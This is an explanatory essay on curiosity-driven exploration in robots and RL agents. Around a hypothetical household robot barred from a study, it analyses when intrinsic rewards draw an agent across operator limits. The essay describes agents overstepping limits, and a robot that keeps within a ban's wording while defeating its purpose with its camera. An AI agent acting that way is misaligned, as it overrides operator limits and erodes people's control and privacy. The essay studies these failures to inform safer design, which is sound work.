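*R-IAC* (Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity) makes four changes. It chooses regions with a probability that rises with their learning progress, so regions with similar progress get similar attention. It keeps the larger parent region available after a split. It splits each region where the two resulting parts differ most in progress. In 10% of choices, it picks a region for its progress and then takes the action there with the largest expected error. Another 30% of actions are random.

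Baranes and Oudeyer compared the two versions on a simulated robot with two arms, one of which carried a camera. The camera could point at a blank wall, at randomly drifting clouds, or at the other arm's hand, whose position the robot could learn to predict. Over 30 simulations of 100,000 actions each, the R-IAC robot spent about three times as much time with the camera on or near the hand as the original version or random action did. The original did only slightly better than random action. The earlier result, learning 2.6 times faster than random, is therefore weak evidence of how the original method would do in a house.

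Both versions reward better prediction. A robot can also measure progress by how well it reaches goals that it sets for itself, which is more efficient when many movements have the same result. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, contrast learning ten ways to push a ball forward with learning to push it in ten directions. In their system, SAGG-RIAC, the robot picks a goal, such as a position for its hand, and tries to reach it. For a robot arm, they score the attempt as

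competence = −(distance left at the end) / (distance at the start),

which runs from −1 for no improvement to 0 for success. The interest of a region of goals is

interest = |sum of older competences − sum of newer competences| / ζ,

where ζ is the number of recent attempts considered, half of them counting as older and half as newer. In typical settings, the robot chooses 70% of its goals from regions in proportion to their interest and 20% at random from the whole space. For the remaining 10% it picks an interesting region and practises near the goal it did worst on.

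The vertical bars mean that a loss of skill is as interesting as a gain. Baranes and Oudeyer wanted a robot with a broken part, for instance, to return to skills it had lost. In their simulation, an arm with 15 joints could reach less than a ninth of the area from which it chose its goals, and during one early phase the rule led the arm to aim almost entirely at places it could not reach. Some regions contained a few reachable points at the edge, so average competence there started high and fell as the arm tried the rest, and the formula counted this fall as interesting. Later the scores in unreachable regions settled at a low level, interest there dropped to zero, and the arm spent most of its time on goals within reach.

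According to Baranes and Oudeyer, the robot also makes little progress and stops trying when an obstacle blocks a goal. They add that once the robot can reliably reach one area, its interest there disappears and new interest appears nearby.

The system coped with goal areas up to about 100 times the size of the part the arm could reach. In larger areas it learned more slowly than an arm that moved its joints at random, and Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person would still have to set at least rough limits. They meant limits that help the robot learn, but the need for them shows that a curious robot doesn't necessarily learn best when left to explore everything.

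### Estimating progress on goals never tried

Dividing goals into regions works when a few numbers describe each goal, such as the coordinates of a hand, but it is much harder when the goals are sentences. A system can keep a separate record for each sentence, but then success at one goal doesn't update the estimates for similar ones. Alternatively, an expert can sort the goals into groups in advance. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a language model learn which goals are similar.

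Their agent was itself a small language model, with 248 million parameters, acting in a text-only world called Little-Zoo. Its tasks ranged from grasping an object to growing plants, then growing herbivores and finally carnivores, each of which needed the one before. MAGELLAN is a second, separately trained copy of the same model that reads a goal and predicts the agent's chance of achieving it. It learns from the agent's recent successes and failures, and the program keeps older versions of it. The estimated progress on a goal g is

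progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|,

where C_now and C_earlier are the chances of success that the current and the older version predict. The agent usually picks its next goal with a probability proportional to this number. The share of goals it picks uniformly at random falls from 100% at the start to 20%. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, practising one goal also changes the estimate for its neighbours.

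Gaven and colleagues gave the agent 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible because the scene lacked something the task required. Only 0.1% of the goals involved growing carnivores. In eight runs of 500,000 attempts, each with a different random starting point, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-made goal groups that achieved at least 90% success in every category of task. A method with expert-made groups learned faster, but it had a large advantage because one of its groups contained all the impossible goals.

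MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by 0.11 on average for goals the agent had never practised, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for separate records, which set the success rate to zero for anything untried. MAGELLAN's error was largest, at 0.30, on the hardest tasks, growing carnivores.

In another experiment, Gaven and colleagues stopped training at various points and replaced every goal with a new one. At one point, the agent was quickly getting better at growing carnivores. MAGELLAN immediately gave the new carnivore goals a high score, and the agent continued learning faster than it did with separate records. At another point, the agent was making no progress on anything, and MAGELLAN's estimates gave it no initial advantage. An agent can therefore be drawn to something it has never tried, but only while it is still improving at something similar. They caution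 against extending their results to real-world settings, since they used small models in a tightly controlled world.

### The drawer, the screen and the closed study

None of these experiments included a place or goal that the learner was forbidden to try, but we can use the formulas to predict how the household robot would treat the closed study. Suppose the robot keeps separate error records for a toy it has mastered, a flickering screen, a kitchen drawer it is still learning to open, and the study. The numbers below are invented. Errors run from 0 to 1, and progress is the average of the earlier four errors minus the average of the latest four.

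| Activity | Earlier four errors | Latest four errors | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mastered toy | 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0 |
| Flickering screen | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 |
| Drawer | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Study, never entered | none | none | no value |
| Study, after one entry | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.35 |
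| Study, four predictions later | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Study, eight predictions later | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Study, twelve predictions later | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |

Before the robot first enters the study, it practises with the drawer. It has no recorded errors for the study, so it has no measured progress there. If the program treats a missing value as zero, the study is no more attractive than the toy or the screen.

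Now suppose the robot gets into the study by chance and stays long enough to make eight predictions, which improve quickly. The study's score rises to 0.35, higher than the drawer's. The original method would choose the study whenever it wasn't acting at random. R-IAC, which chooses in proportion to progress, would pick the study for about 58% of the choices it bases on progress (0.35 out of a total of 0.60). As the robot learns the room, the score falls to 0.25, then 0.15, then zero.

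A single entry has this effect only if the robot learns something measurable. If the study contains only printed pages that the robot can't make sense of, its errors stay near 0.9 and the score stays at zero. A quick look from the doorway may also be too short, because with the typical 2007 settings the robot needs about 40 predictions to fill both averages, which takes about 40 seconds at the Playground robot's pace.

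How the robot first enters the study therefore matters a great deal. It could enter through random action. If 35% of its actions are random and one random action in a thousand takes it into the study, it will enter about once every 2,900 actions, or every 48 minutes at one action per second. Over several days of free exploration, a first entry is almost certain. Curiosity would drive the extra visits that follow, but not that first entry.

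A robot that sets its own goals, as in SAGG-RIAC, picks some of them at random. If 5% of the possible goals are in the study and the robot picks 20% of its goals at random, one goal in a hundred will be a random pick in the study. The robot would go there on purpose, but not because of its progress score. Baranes and Oudeyer included a version that chose all its goals at random. Comparing the robot with a version like that would separate the effect of setting goals from the effect of rewarding progress.

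The other way the robot could become attracted to the study is by generalising from similar places. If the program has grouped the study door with the bedroom doors, opening it has the same score as opening those. A model like MAGELLAN could reach a similar estimate without fixed groups. The attraction should then be strongest while the robot is still learning about the bedrooms and disappear once it has mastered them. With a novelty bonus, the attraction may instead grow once the bedrooms are mastered, so an observer could tell the two rewards apart by the timing of the first entries into the study.

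Grouping the rooms together also affects the robot's behavior just after it first enters the study, because the robot's large prediction errors there raise the average error in the shared record. Under the original formula, this rise counts as negative progress and discourages another visit until the program puts the study in its own region. Under a formula that ignores the sign of the change, such as a version of SAGG-RIAC's applied to prediction errors, the same rise encourages another visit.

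Distance also limits what a robot explores under the original method and R-IAC, because both choose only the next action. Baranes and Oudeyer acknowledge that neither can plan a route through places that offer no progress. A robot using either method might open the study door whenever it was beside it, but never set out for it from the kitchen. A robot that chooses the study as a goal would travel there from the kitchen.

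The robot's attraction to the study ends when it stops learning there, but it can return. If the family rearranges the study, the robot's predictions there become wrong again and it has something new to learn. Locking the door could have a similar effect on a SAGG-RIAC robot that already knows how to get in. Its competence at reaching goals in the study would suddenly drop, and because the formula assigns interest to a drop, the robot would try the door more often for a while. This burst would end once its recent attempts had all failed equally badly. A lock fitted before exploration begins should not cause the burst, because a robot that has never got in has no skill to lose.

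## What counts as an operator's limit and as unsanctioned exploration

Suppose the robot keeps rattling a locked study door but never gets in. Whether it has broken a rule depends on what the family forbade: being in the study, opening the door, or touching the door at all. To judge whether a robot has crossed an operator limit, an observer must know exactly which places and actions the limit covers. The observer doesn't need to know what information the robot had about the limit, though that matters for deciding what to fix.

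### How a limit reaches the agent

The family's ban can reach the robot in five forms, alone or in combination.

| Form | Example | What crossing it means | Whether the robot could know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical barrier | A lock on the study door | Getting past the lock | It can learn that the door doesn't open, but not that anyone wants it shut |
| Filter on actions | A program that stops the wheels at the threshold | Getting in by a movement the program fails to catch | Only if it receives the rule, or detects that some commands have no effect |
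| Cost in the training objective | A charge for each entry | Entering and incurring the charge | After a charge, or by generalising from similar ones |
| Instruction | "Stay out of the study" | Doing what the words forbid | Yes, if it can interpret the words and recognise the room |
| Unstated expectation | Nobody mentions the letters in the desk | Doing what the family would have forbidden if asked | Only by inference from context |

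A barrier can keep the robot out of a room, but the robot can't tell from the barrier alone that the room is off limits, because a locked door and a jammed one feel the same to a robot arm. The ban still applies when the barrier is gone. If someone leaves the study unlocked and the robot rolls in, it has crossed the limit without having to get past a barrier.

A filter removes an option before the robot compares it with others, while a cost leaves the option open but makes it less attractive. The AI company Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its document on how its Claude language models should behave. It wants Claude to make most decisions by weighing costs and benefits, but to treat a few "hard constraints", such as never giving serious help to people trying to build weapons of mass casualties, as "boundaries or filters on the space of acceptable actions". Claude is not supposed to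 cross one, however persuasive the argument for doing so. Anthropic relies on the model itself to apply these constraints, whereas a robot's filter can be a separate program that works regardless of what the policy has learned.

Hard constraints restrict only Claude's own actions, so Claude can always comply with all of them by declining to act. Similarly, a robot in the hall can comply with a ban on entering the study by standing still. But if the family announces the ban while the robot is in the study, standing still no longer complies.

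When an operator sets a penalty for an action, it can be unclear whether the operator forbids the action or allows it when the reward is large enough. Suppose the training objective subtracts 5 for entering the study, and the robot expects intrinsic reward worth 8 inside. The objective then favors entering, but doing so still crosses the operator's limit, because the family wanted the robot to stay out. An engineer who records penalties separately from reward can at least count such entries, which a single total would hide.

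It also matters who may change an instruction. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a test in which a language model making a robot's decisions receives the locations, people and safety rules as text, followed by a scene and an instruction. In one version, the robot has asked the person to clarify. If the original instruction was already clear, the person confirms it, which tests whether insistence can get the model to do something unsafe. If a guest in the family's house insists that the robot fetch a pen from the study, the ban still holds unless the family has given guests the authority to lift it.

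An agent has to guess at expectations nobody stated. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Anthropic says that if nobody has told Claude whether its instructions are confidential, it should judge from context, including how sensitive the instructions seem. A household robot might similarly infer that it shouldn't read letters in a closed drawer.

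Unstated expectations are hard to count as limits, because a family may discover one only when the robot violates it. For a fair test, someone should write the expectations down before the robot starts exploring. Otherwise, anything that annoys the family could later count as a violation.

### Hazards, prohibitions and wasted time

Researchers often use "unsafe" for different things. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives two examples of states that a learning agent shouldn't explore: driving a robot into a ditch and writing an embarrassing email to one's boss. The ditch can damage the robot, but the email is a mistake only because of how people will react.

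A hazard, such as a stair edge or the lava in many simulated test worlds, causes harm whether or not anyone has forbidden it. A prohibition, such as the ban on entering the study, exists because the operator decided on it. Irrelevant behavior, such as flipping a light switch for three hours, is harmless and permitted, but nobody needs it. One can tell the three apart by asking what would change if the family gave the robot permission. The stair edge would be just as dangerous, the study would become an ordinary room, and nothing would change for the light switch, because the robot was always allowed to use it.

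A robot also has to learn about each in a different way. It can learn from the damage that falling is harmful. It has to learn about the ban from the family, because nothing it could sense inside the study would reveal it. Whether an activity is irrelevant depends on which tasks the family will set later.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests only for hazards. It gives robot models instructions in 91 simulated household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm, and in 12 similar scenes where nothing is at risk. The hazards come from safety standards and insurance surveys, and a judge decides from the state of the simulation whether harm occurred. The benchmark leaves out hazards such as chemical burns and gas leaks because the simulated objects have no temperature or contents. Harm counts even if nobody in the scene has forbidden the action. To catch a forbidden visit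 to the study, this kind of judge would also need the family's rule, because the robot's visit can leave the room physically unchanged.

Results about lava may not carry over to closed rooms. If falling into lava ends the run, the agent can't earn any more intrinsic reward, so a curious agent can learn to avoid lava without any added penalty. An agent that enters a closed room, such as the study, can still earn intrinsic reward afterward.

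The three cases that Baldassarre and colleagues warn about belong to different categories. Fragile objects carry a risk of property damage, whether or not anyone has mentioned them. Entering the forbidden room violates a prohibition. An expectation of privacy usually protects the personal bag, and nobody states it because most people don't need to be told.

Baldassarre and colleagues propose a single framework to deal with both cases like these and time wasted on irrelevant learning. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) concentrate on the wasted time. But steering a robot towards useful knowledge won't necessarily keep it out of the family's study. If the family often asks for books left there, learning the room's layout is useful but still forbidden.

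### Purposes, desires and goals

The Purpose framework of Baldassarre and colleagues describes how what people want should connect to what a robot does. It has three levels:

- A purpose is what a designer or user wants, stated without reference to a particular place. Their example is having fruit sorted into different containers.
- A desire is the robot's internal version of a purpose. The designer can build it in, in which case they call it a need, or the robot can learn it from a user, in which case they call it a mission. Needs can include a charged battery, ethical constraints and curiosity itself.
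- A goal is what satisfies the desire in a particular setting. In one kitchen it might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another, apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

They define a purpose mathematically by assigning a utility, a number for how desirable something is, to each point p in a space of possible outcomes P:

purpose = { p in P : u(p) ≠ 0 }

For the fruit, P might record how many pieces are in the right container, with u rising with that number. They add that a negative utility could define an "avoidance purpose". The closed study fits here, since P could have just two points, "robot in the study" with a utility of −1 and "robot elsewhere" with a utility of 0.

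People and robots have different senses, so the same purpose corresponds to different observations for each. The family recognises the study by its desk and bookshelves, while the robot may recognise it by its position on a map. Baldassarre and colleagues require both sets of observations to pick out the same physical states, which they call triangular alignment. If the study has a second door from the garden, and the robot's map shows that end of the room as part of the garden, the robot could enter the study without recording a violation. If the map instead showed part of the hall as the study, the robot would avoid that part for no reason. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest measuring how much the two sets of states overlap, with more weight on the states that matter most, but they don't specify a measure.

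The 2024 version of the paper names five problems that a designer has to solve:

- *Purpose–desire alignment* means making sure that the robot's needs and missions match what people want. A robot that the family scolds for entering the study might learn to stay out only when someone is home.
- *Purpose–goal grounding* means finding the right goals in a new place, for instance working out which of five doors leads to the study.
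- *Purpose-based attention and exploration* means using purposes to direct what the robot looks at and tries, so that it learns faster.
- *Arbitration* means deciding which desire to follow when there are several.
- *The multi-robot problem* is how several robots can serve one purpose together.

A later revision calls the overall problem the autonomy-alignment problem and renames desires "robot purposes". It divides the problem into four parts: alignment, arbitration, grounding, and acquiring the competence to reach the goals. Competence can make a limit harder to keep. Baldassarre and colleagues mention learning to open doors as something a robot may need to get around a house, but the same skill would let it into the study.

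Arbitration matters most for a curious robot, because the framework treats curiosity and the ban as two desires in the same robot. The designer can rank desires in a "hard hierarchy", in which the robot must fully satisfy some desires, such as not hurting people, before others have any influence. Alternatively, the robot can trade desires off by multiplying each one's utility by its priority. Suppose the ban has priority 3 and gives entering the study a utility of −1, while novelty has priority 5 and gives it a utility of 0.8. If the robot adds the results, it gets −3 + 4 = 1 and goes in, because novelty outweighs the ban. Under a hard hierarchy with the ban on top, it stays out however large the novelty term is.

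Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022) point out in *Getting Priorities Right* that curiosity can also conflict with an agent's more urgent needs, such as keeping itself running. One response is to let the agent adjust its priorities. Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021) did this in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose* with a Baxter robot that assembled blocks. The robot had separate weights for assembly, human approval and energy, each starting at 0.5. Every 500 steps, the program could try new weights, and it kept those that performed better overall. Halfway through the 20,000 steps, the task changed so that the robot also had to show its work to a supervisor, and the program adapted the weights. Romero and colleagues concluded that the order of the weights matters rather than their absolute size.

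Their design allows for exploration drives, but this experiment included none, so we can't learn from it how curiosity and human approval would balance. It does suggest that if the ban on entering the study is one of the adjustable weights, the program may lower that weight whenever doing so improves the overall score. A designer who wants a firm limit should make it something the program can't change.

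Baldassarre and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of an unstated expectation becoming a limit. An owner switches on a new robot before giving it any purpose. The robot has a built-in need to be near a smiling person, so it visits the owner. The visits are welcome by day but not when the owner is asleep. The owner hadn't thought to say so, and makes this limit explicit only after watching the robot.

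This scenario is a thought experiment, and the framework is a theoretical proposal. The European Union's PILLAR-Robots project, which helped fund it, aims to build and test robots that use purposes in this way, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

### When curiosity is the cause

Unsanctioned exploration is exploratory action that crosses an operator limit. An action is exploratory if it serves to gather information, or if it departs at random from the action the agent currently estimates to be best. A crossing is curiosity-driven if the intrinsic reward caused it, meaning that it would not have happened without that reward. A crossing can therefore be exploratory without being curiosity-driven, or the reverse.

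To find out whether curiosity caused a robot to open the study door, researchers have to remove the curiosity reward from the start of learning and keep everything else the same. The reward may already have shaped the robot's policy by the time it opens the door. If researchers removed the reward only then, the robot might still open the door, and they would wrongly conclude that curiosity was not the cause.

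Two identical robots can also behave differently by chance, so researchers have to compare groups rather than single robots. Suppose 60 of 100 curious robots go into the study within three days, and so do 20 of 100 robots without the reward. Curiosity then accounts for at least 40 of the 60 entries, or two-thirds. The share could be higher if curiosity also keeps some robots out, for instance by holding them in front of the television. Researchers can't tell from these counts which robots went in because of curiosity.

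**The robot wanders in by chance.** This is unsanctioned exploration, since random moves are exploratory. It is not curiosity-driven if a robot without the reward would have made the same random move in the same place. But if the robot was in the hall only because the reward had drawn it away from its charging station, the crossing is curiosity-driven, even though no reward drew it into the study.

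**The robot enters to finish a chore.** A robot that enters the study to fetch a book has crossed the limit, but it isn't exploring, and curiosity usually isn't the cause. But if it knows where the book is only because it entered the study out of curiosity last week, today's entry is curiosity-driven too. The definition is broad here, so a researcher who cares only about exploration should count such entries separately.

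The definition can also be too narrow. If the chore and the curiosity reward would each have been enough to send the robot in, it would still enter without the reward, so the definition doesn't count the entry. To find out whether curiosity alone would have been enough, a researcher would have to remove the chore instead.

**The robot never learned of the rule.** Perhaps the family told the installer, who forgot to enter the ban. Anthropic's hard constraints are meant mainly for cases where Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that an action is forbidden, so Claude could unknowingly contribute to a forbidden outcome without violating one. For an operator limit, it makes more sense to count the entry as a crossing anyway, because the confidential papers are just as exposed. Curiosity may have driven the entry, but this isn't evidence that it outweighed the ban, since the robot had no ban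 to weigh against its reward. The remedy is to give the robot the rule. A researcher should therefore record, for every crossing, whether the robot had been given the limit and in what form.

Suppose a family bans its robot from being in the study, and the robot opens the door to look in but keeps its wheels in the hall. It hasn't broken the ban as stated, but it has defeated the ban's purpose if it can read the family's papers through its camera. A curious robot is especially likely to do this, because rewards for novelty, surprise and information gain depend on what it observes, and it can observe a good deal without going in. A family worried about its papers should forbid the robot to open the study door, or to point its camera into the study when someone else has left the door open.

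## The argument that curiosity pulls an agent across limits

Keeping a curious robot out of a room might make the room more attractive to it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The agent earns intrinsic reward for encountering what is unfamiliar.
2. While the agent obeys a limit, whatever lies beyond the limit stays unfamiliar, and the places it may visit become familiar.
3. The agent can anticipate the reward for entering a place where it has never been.
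4. Nothing else in the agent's objective outweighs that reward.

If all four hold, the agent's incentive to cross the limit grows the longer it obeys, because the forbidden place's bonus stays the same while the alternatives become less rewarding.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) observes that common exploration methods either act at random or treat untried actions optimistically, and so make no attempt to avoid danger. *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration* (2020) warns that an agent using its method might treat harmful situations, such as car crashes, as novel because they are rare. An effective limit makes whatever it rules out rare, so an agent might treat that as novel too.

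### Two rooms and a fixed penalty

A small calculation shows how the incentive builds up. Suppose the household robot repeatedly chooses between the living room, which it may enter, and the study, which it may not. Entering a room it has visited N times earns a bonus of 1/√(N+1). Entering the study also carries a fixed penalty of 0.5. The robot picks the room with the larger net value, or the living room if the two are equal.

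At first the living room is worth 1 and the study 0.5, so the robot goes to the living room. Over the first three visits, the living room's value falls to 0.71, 0.58 and then 0.50, which ties with the study. After the fourth visit it is 0.45, and the robot enters the study.

| Entry into the study | Living-room visits so far | Value of living room | Value of study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | 0.447 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
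| Second | 23 | 0.204 | 0.707 − 0.5 = 0.207 |
| Third | 167 | 0.0772 | 0.577 − 0.5 = 0.0774 |
| Fourth | Never happens | Always above 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

The penalty stops the robot only after three entries. If the family is worried about confidential papers, the first entry may already have exposed them.

The robot makes its kth entry to the study only if 1/√k is larger than the penalty, so a penalty of 0.25 allows 15 entries and a penalty of 0.1 allows 99. A penalty of 1 or more allows none, because the bonus never exceeds 1. A penalty just below 1 mostly delays entry. With a penalty of 0.9, the robot enters the study once, after 100 visits to the living room. With 0.99, it enters once, after 10,000 visits. An engineer who tested the robot with the 0.99 penalty for a few thousand visits would wrongly conclude that the penalty prevented entry.

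Adding permitted rooms also delays the robot's first entry into the study. With four permitted rooms and the original penalty of 0.5, the robot makes 16 visits, four to each permitted room, before it enters the study.

This model is greatly simplified. The robot considers only its next choice, never acts at random and has no chores. It knows the penalty before it has received it. It can count its visits exactly, the rooms never change, and it doesn't treat the study as similar to rooms it knows. It also applies the bonus to a room it has never entered, which many real agents don't do. Several of these simplifications favour the argument, and the main objections come from dropping them.

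### Rewards that don't depend on unfamiliarity

Empowerment is the clearest exception to the first premise. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, contrast it with motivations that compare new information with what the agent has already learned. Because empowerment doesn't fall with familiarity, the study doesn't gradually become more attractive while the agent obeys the limit.

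The robot's rating of a place it has never entered depends on how it estimates empowerment. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) treats every outcome of an untried action as equally likely, which gives unexplored states low empowerment. With this estimate, the robot would give a low rating to a study it had never entered.

But empowerment can give a robot a different reason to open doors. *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (2018) describes an agent in a simulated three-room apartment whose approximate empowerment reward favoured positions near the doors, where it had the most options. Salge and colleagues let an agent rearrange the blocks in a world inspired by Minecraft. It dealt with hazards well enough to survive, then made more of the world accessible to itself.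 Such an agent has a reason to open a closed door from the first day, however familiar the other rooms are.

Learning progress is a partial exception, since a robot that keeps separate records has no measured progress in a room it has never entered. Hou and colleagues observed the corresponding pattern in Montezuma's Revenge, where their learning-progress reward faded as the agent ran out of new things to explore. The reward jumped about 20 million steps into training, after the agent had entered a region it had not seen before, so the jump can't have caused the entry.

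A designer can also give an agent a negative value for novelty instead of a positive one. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes such an agent, which relies on a mentor who knows a safe action. A household robot built this way would have a reason to avoid the study while it was unfamiliar. It would also have a reason to avoid an unfamiliar kitchen drawer, so the family would have to guide much of its learning.

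### Permitted places that stay interesting

The second premise assumes that permitted places become boring, but a flickering television may keep the living room interesting. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows mathematically that this problem affects several intrinsic rewards.

Their example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing. If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display stays off. If it plays, the display keeps showing random digits and colours, and the agent never gets the answer directly. The agent already knows the rule that generates the display, so it has nothing to learn from watching.

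Viteri and colleagues calculated that, with a bonus of 1/√(N+1) for each observation, every optimal policy skips the inspection if the agent adds up its rewards over 64 steps or more. The display keeps producing a mixture of observations, whereas an agent that has inspected the machine sees almost only zeros. They found that rewards for surprise also favour skipping the inspection, however much weight the agent gives to later rewards. Empowerment does too, because the agent's buttons affect the active display.

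These results describe the best policy for each reward, which an agent that is still learning may not find. But they show that a robot can maximise a curiosity reward by staying with the living-room television and never looking into the far more informative study. In the two-room calculation, suppose the television adds a constant 0.5 to the reward for every living-room visit. The living-room reward then always exceeds 0.5, the maximum reward in the study, so the robot never crosses.

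By contrast, Viteri and colleagues prove that a reward for the total information gained, with no discount for later gains, always favours a policy that explores strictly better. The proof assumes a finite number of possible worlds, none of which the agent has ruled out in advance. Using such a reward to solve the noisy television problem may increase the robot's incentive to cross the limit, because the television was one of the things keeping it in the living room.

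The second premise also assumes that the study stays unfamiliar to the robot as long as the robot stays out. This is less certain if the robot judges novelty by appearance, since the study may look like the bedrooms. The family could also train the robot's novelty estimate on photographs of the study taken before the papers arrived, which might make the room less novel but wouldn't change how novel the papers are.

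### Anticipating reward behind a closed door

A novelty bonus can't attract a robot to the study before its first entry unless the robot can predict the bonus. In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) point out that many agents have no reliable way to do this. These agents add the bonus to the reward after they act, which raises their estimates only for actions they have already tried. Their estimates for untried actions usually start near zero, the lowest possible value when no reward is negative.

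Rashid and colleagues describe an agent with two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other worth 1. The agent's estimates of both values start at zero, so it picks an action at random. The reward raises that action's estimate above zero, and if the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, it never tries the other. An extra reward for the action it has just taken makes this worse. A household robot of this kind might keep returning to the living room and enter the study only by chance or because it generalised from other rooms.

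They treat this as a fault and repair it. When their agent chooses, it adds

C / (N + 1)ᴹ

to the estimated value of every action, including those it has never tried. N is the number of times it has taken the action, and the engineer sets C and M. With C = 1 and M = 1/2, this is the bonus in the two-room calculation. On tasks where rewards are hard to find, the repaired agent did better than one that received the bonus only afterwards.

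Planning is another way to anticipate novelty. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) argues that rewards calculated after an agent has reached something new send it back to things that were new last time. The paper's agent, Plan2Explore, learns a world model from camera images and uses it to predict what would follow from different actions. It trains its policy on these predicted sequences, using disagreement among five predictors as the reward.

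Across 20 simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore prepared an agent for later tasks better than earlier exploration methods did, and almost as well as training with the task reward from the start. The tasks involved movements such as standing, walking and flipping, so the results don't show how well a world model can predict what is inside a closed room.

The third premise is therefore false for some simple agents. It is more likely to hold for agents that explore well, because anticipating novelty helps make them efficient. A manufacturer that picks the best available exploration method may also pick one to which the argument applies.

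### What could outweigh the reward

Whether the fourth premise holds depends more on the designer than on curiosity. In the two-room calculation, a penalty of 1 is enough because the bonus has a known maximum, but many curiosity rewards, such as random network distillation, have no obvious maximum. Burda and colleagues divide the random network distillation reward by a running estimate of how much the agent's total intrinsic reward varies. This helps training, but the same amount of novelty can then produce different rewards at different times, so a penalty that is large enough at first may later be too small.

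The designer could instead shrink the weight on the curiosity reward during training, as Caron and colleagues describe. In the two-room calculation, the weight is 1 throughout. If the designer cuts it to 0.5 before the robot's fourth visit to the living room, the study's net value drops to zero and the robot never enters. A cut after the fourth visit may be too late to keep it out. Useful work in the permitted rooms has an effect similar to the television's. A chore that reliably earns 0.5 on each living-room visit would also keep the robot out of the study.

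A filter avoids the need to set weights. The agent in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) explores only with policies that are very likely to be safe. This approach would keep the robot out of the study if someone had included the family's ban in the definition of "safe".

### Returning to danger without dying

The most suggestive evidence for the argument comes from agents that Burda and colleagues trained in 2018, using both the game score and a random network distillation bonus as rewards. Once these agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent would jump back and forth over a moving skull, move in between laser gates, or step on and off disappearing bridges. Agents playing Pitfall! behaved similarly.

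The paper tentatively suggests that dangerous states remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach, which keeps the bonus high. This is close to the second premise, except that the states are rare because they are difficult to reach rather than because the agent obeys a limit. The timing fits the fourth premise, since the behaviour appeared when the agent had no more points to pursue. In one episode with labelled bonus peaks, eight peaks came with narrow escapes from an enemy and four with the loss of a life.

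But this evidence comes from watching the agents play. Burda and colleagues give no counts of the behaviour and don't say whether agents trained without the bonus did the same. The behaviour may also be partly due to the agents' intrinsic reward continuing after a "game over". Burda and colleagues chose this because they thought ending the reward there might make an agent too cautious to try a risky route to a secret room. In tests without the score, these agents found more rooms than agents whose intrinsic reward ended with the game.

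Another 2018 result seems to point the other way. In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues found that agents rewarded only for surprise learned to avoid dying, even though dying carried no penalty. Dying returned an agent to the start of the game, which it had seen often and could predict well. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated during play. Losing the last life restores the full wall, so a curious agent gets more reward by staying alive.

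The two results are compatible. Narrow escapes are unusual and death leads back to familiar scenes, so an agent can earn the most reward by staying close to the skull without touching it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) concludes that this kind of death avoidance can't ensure safety, because it depends on restarts being boring. If dying led to a new level, the same reward would favour dying. The household robot's incentive to enter the study also depends on what happens next. If someone immediately carries it back to its charging station, it ends up somewhere familiar, like the game agent after a restart, but if nobody notices, it can keep exploring.

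### Curiosity and control on a grid with lava

Mantiuk and colleagues counted both discoveries and deaths. Their agents started in a corner of a grid world and had to pass through a gap between walls and lava to reach the rest. Falling into lava ended the attempt. An agent could reach a larger area beyond by a short route over slippery ice or by a longer, more reliable one. Each agent had 10,000 steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times.

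The agent rewarded for information gain discovered more states than any other, including the one rewarded for novelty. It also died often, because it kept trying to predict where it would slide on the ice and ended up in the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed at its starting point and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and avoided the uncontrollable parts once it recognised them. It made more discoveries per death than the agent rewarded for information gain alone. Mantiuk and colleagues write that the combination explores better than empowerment alone and more safely than information gain alone.

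Counting discoveries per death avoids rewarding an agent for standing still. But the ratio is undefined for an agent that never dies. It can also hide a serious risk, because an agent that makes many discoveries before dying once scores well, even if that death would destroy a real robot.

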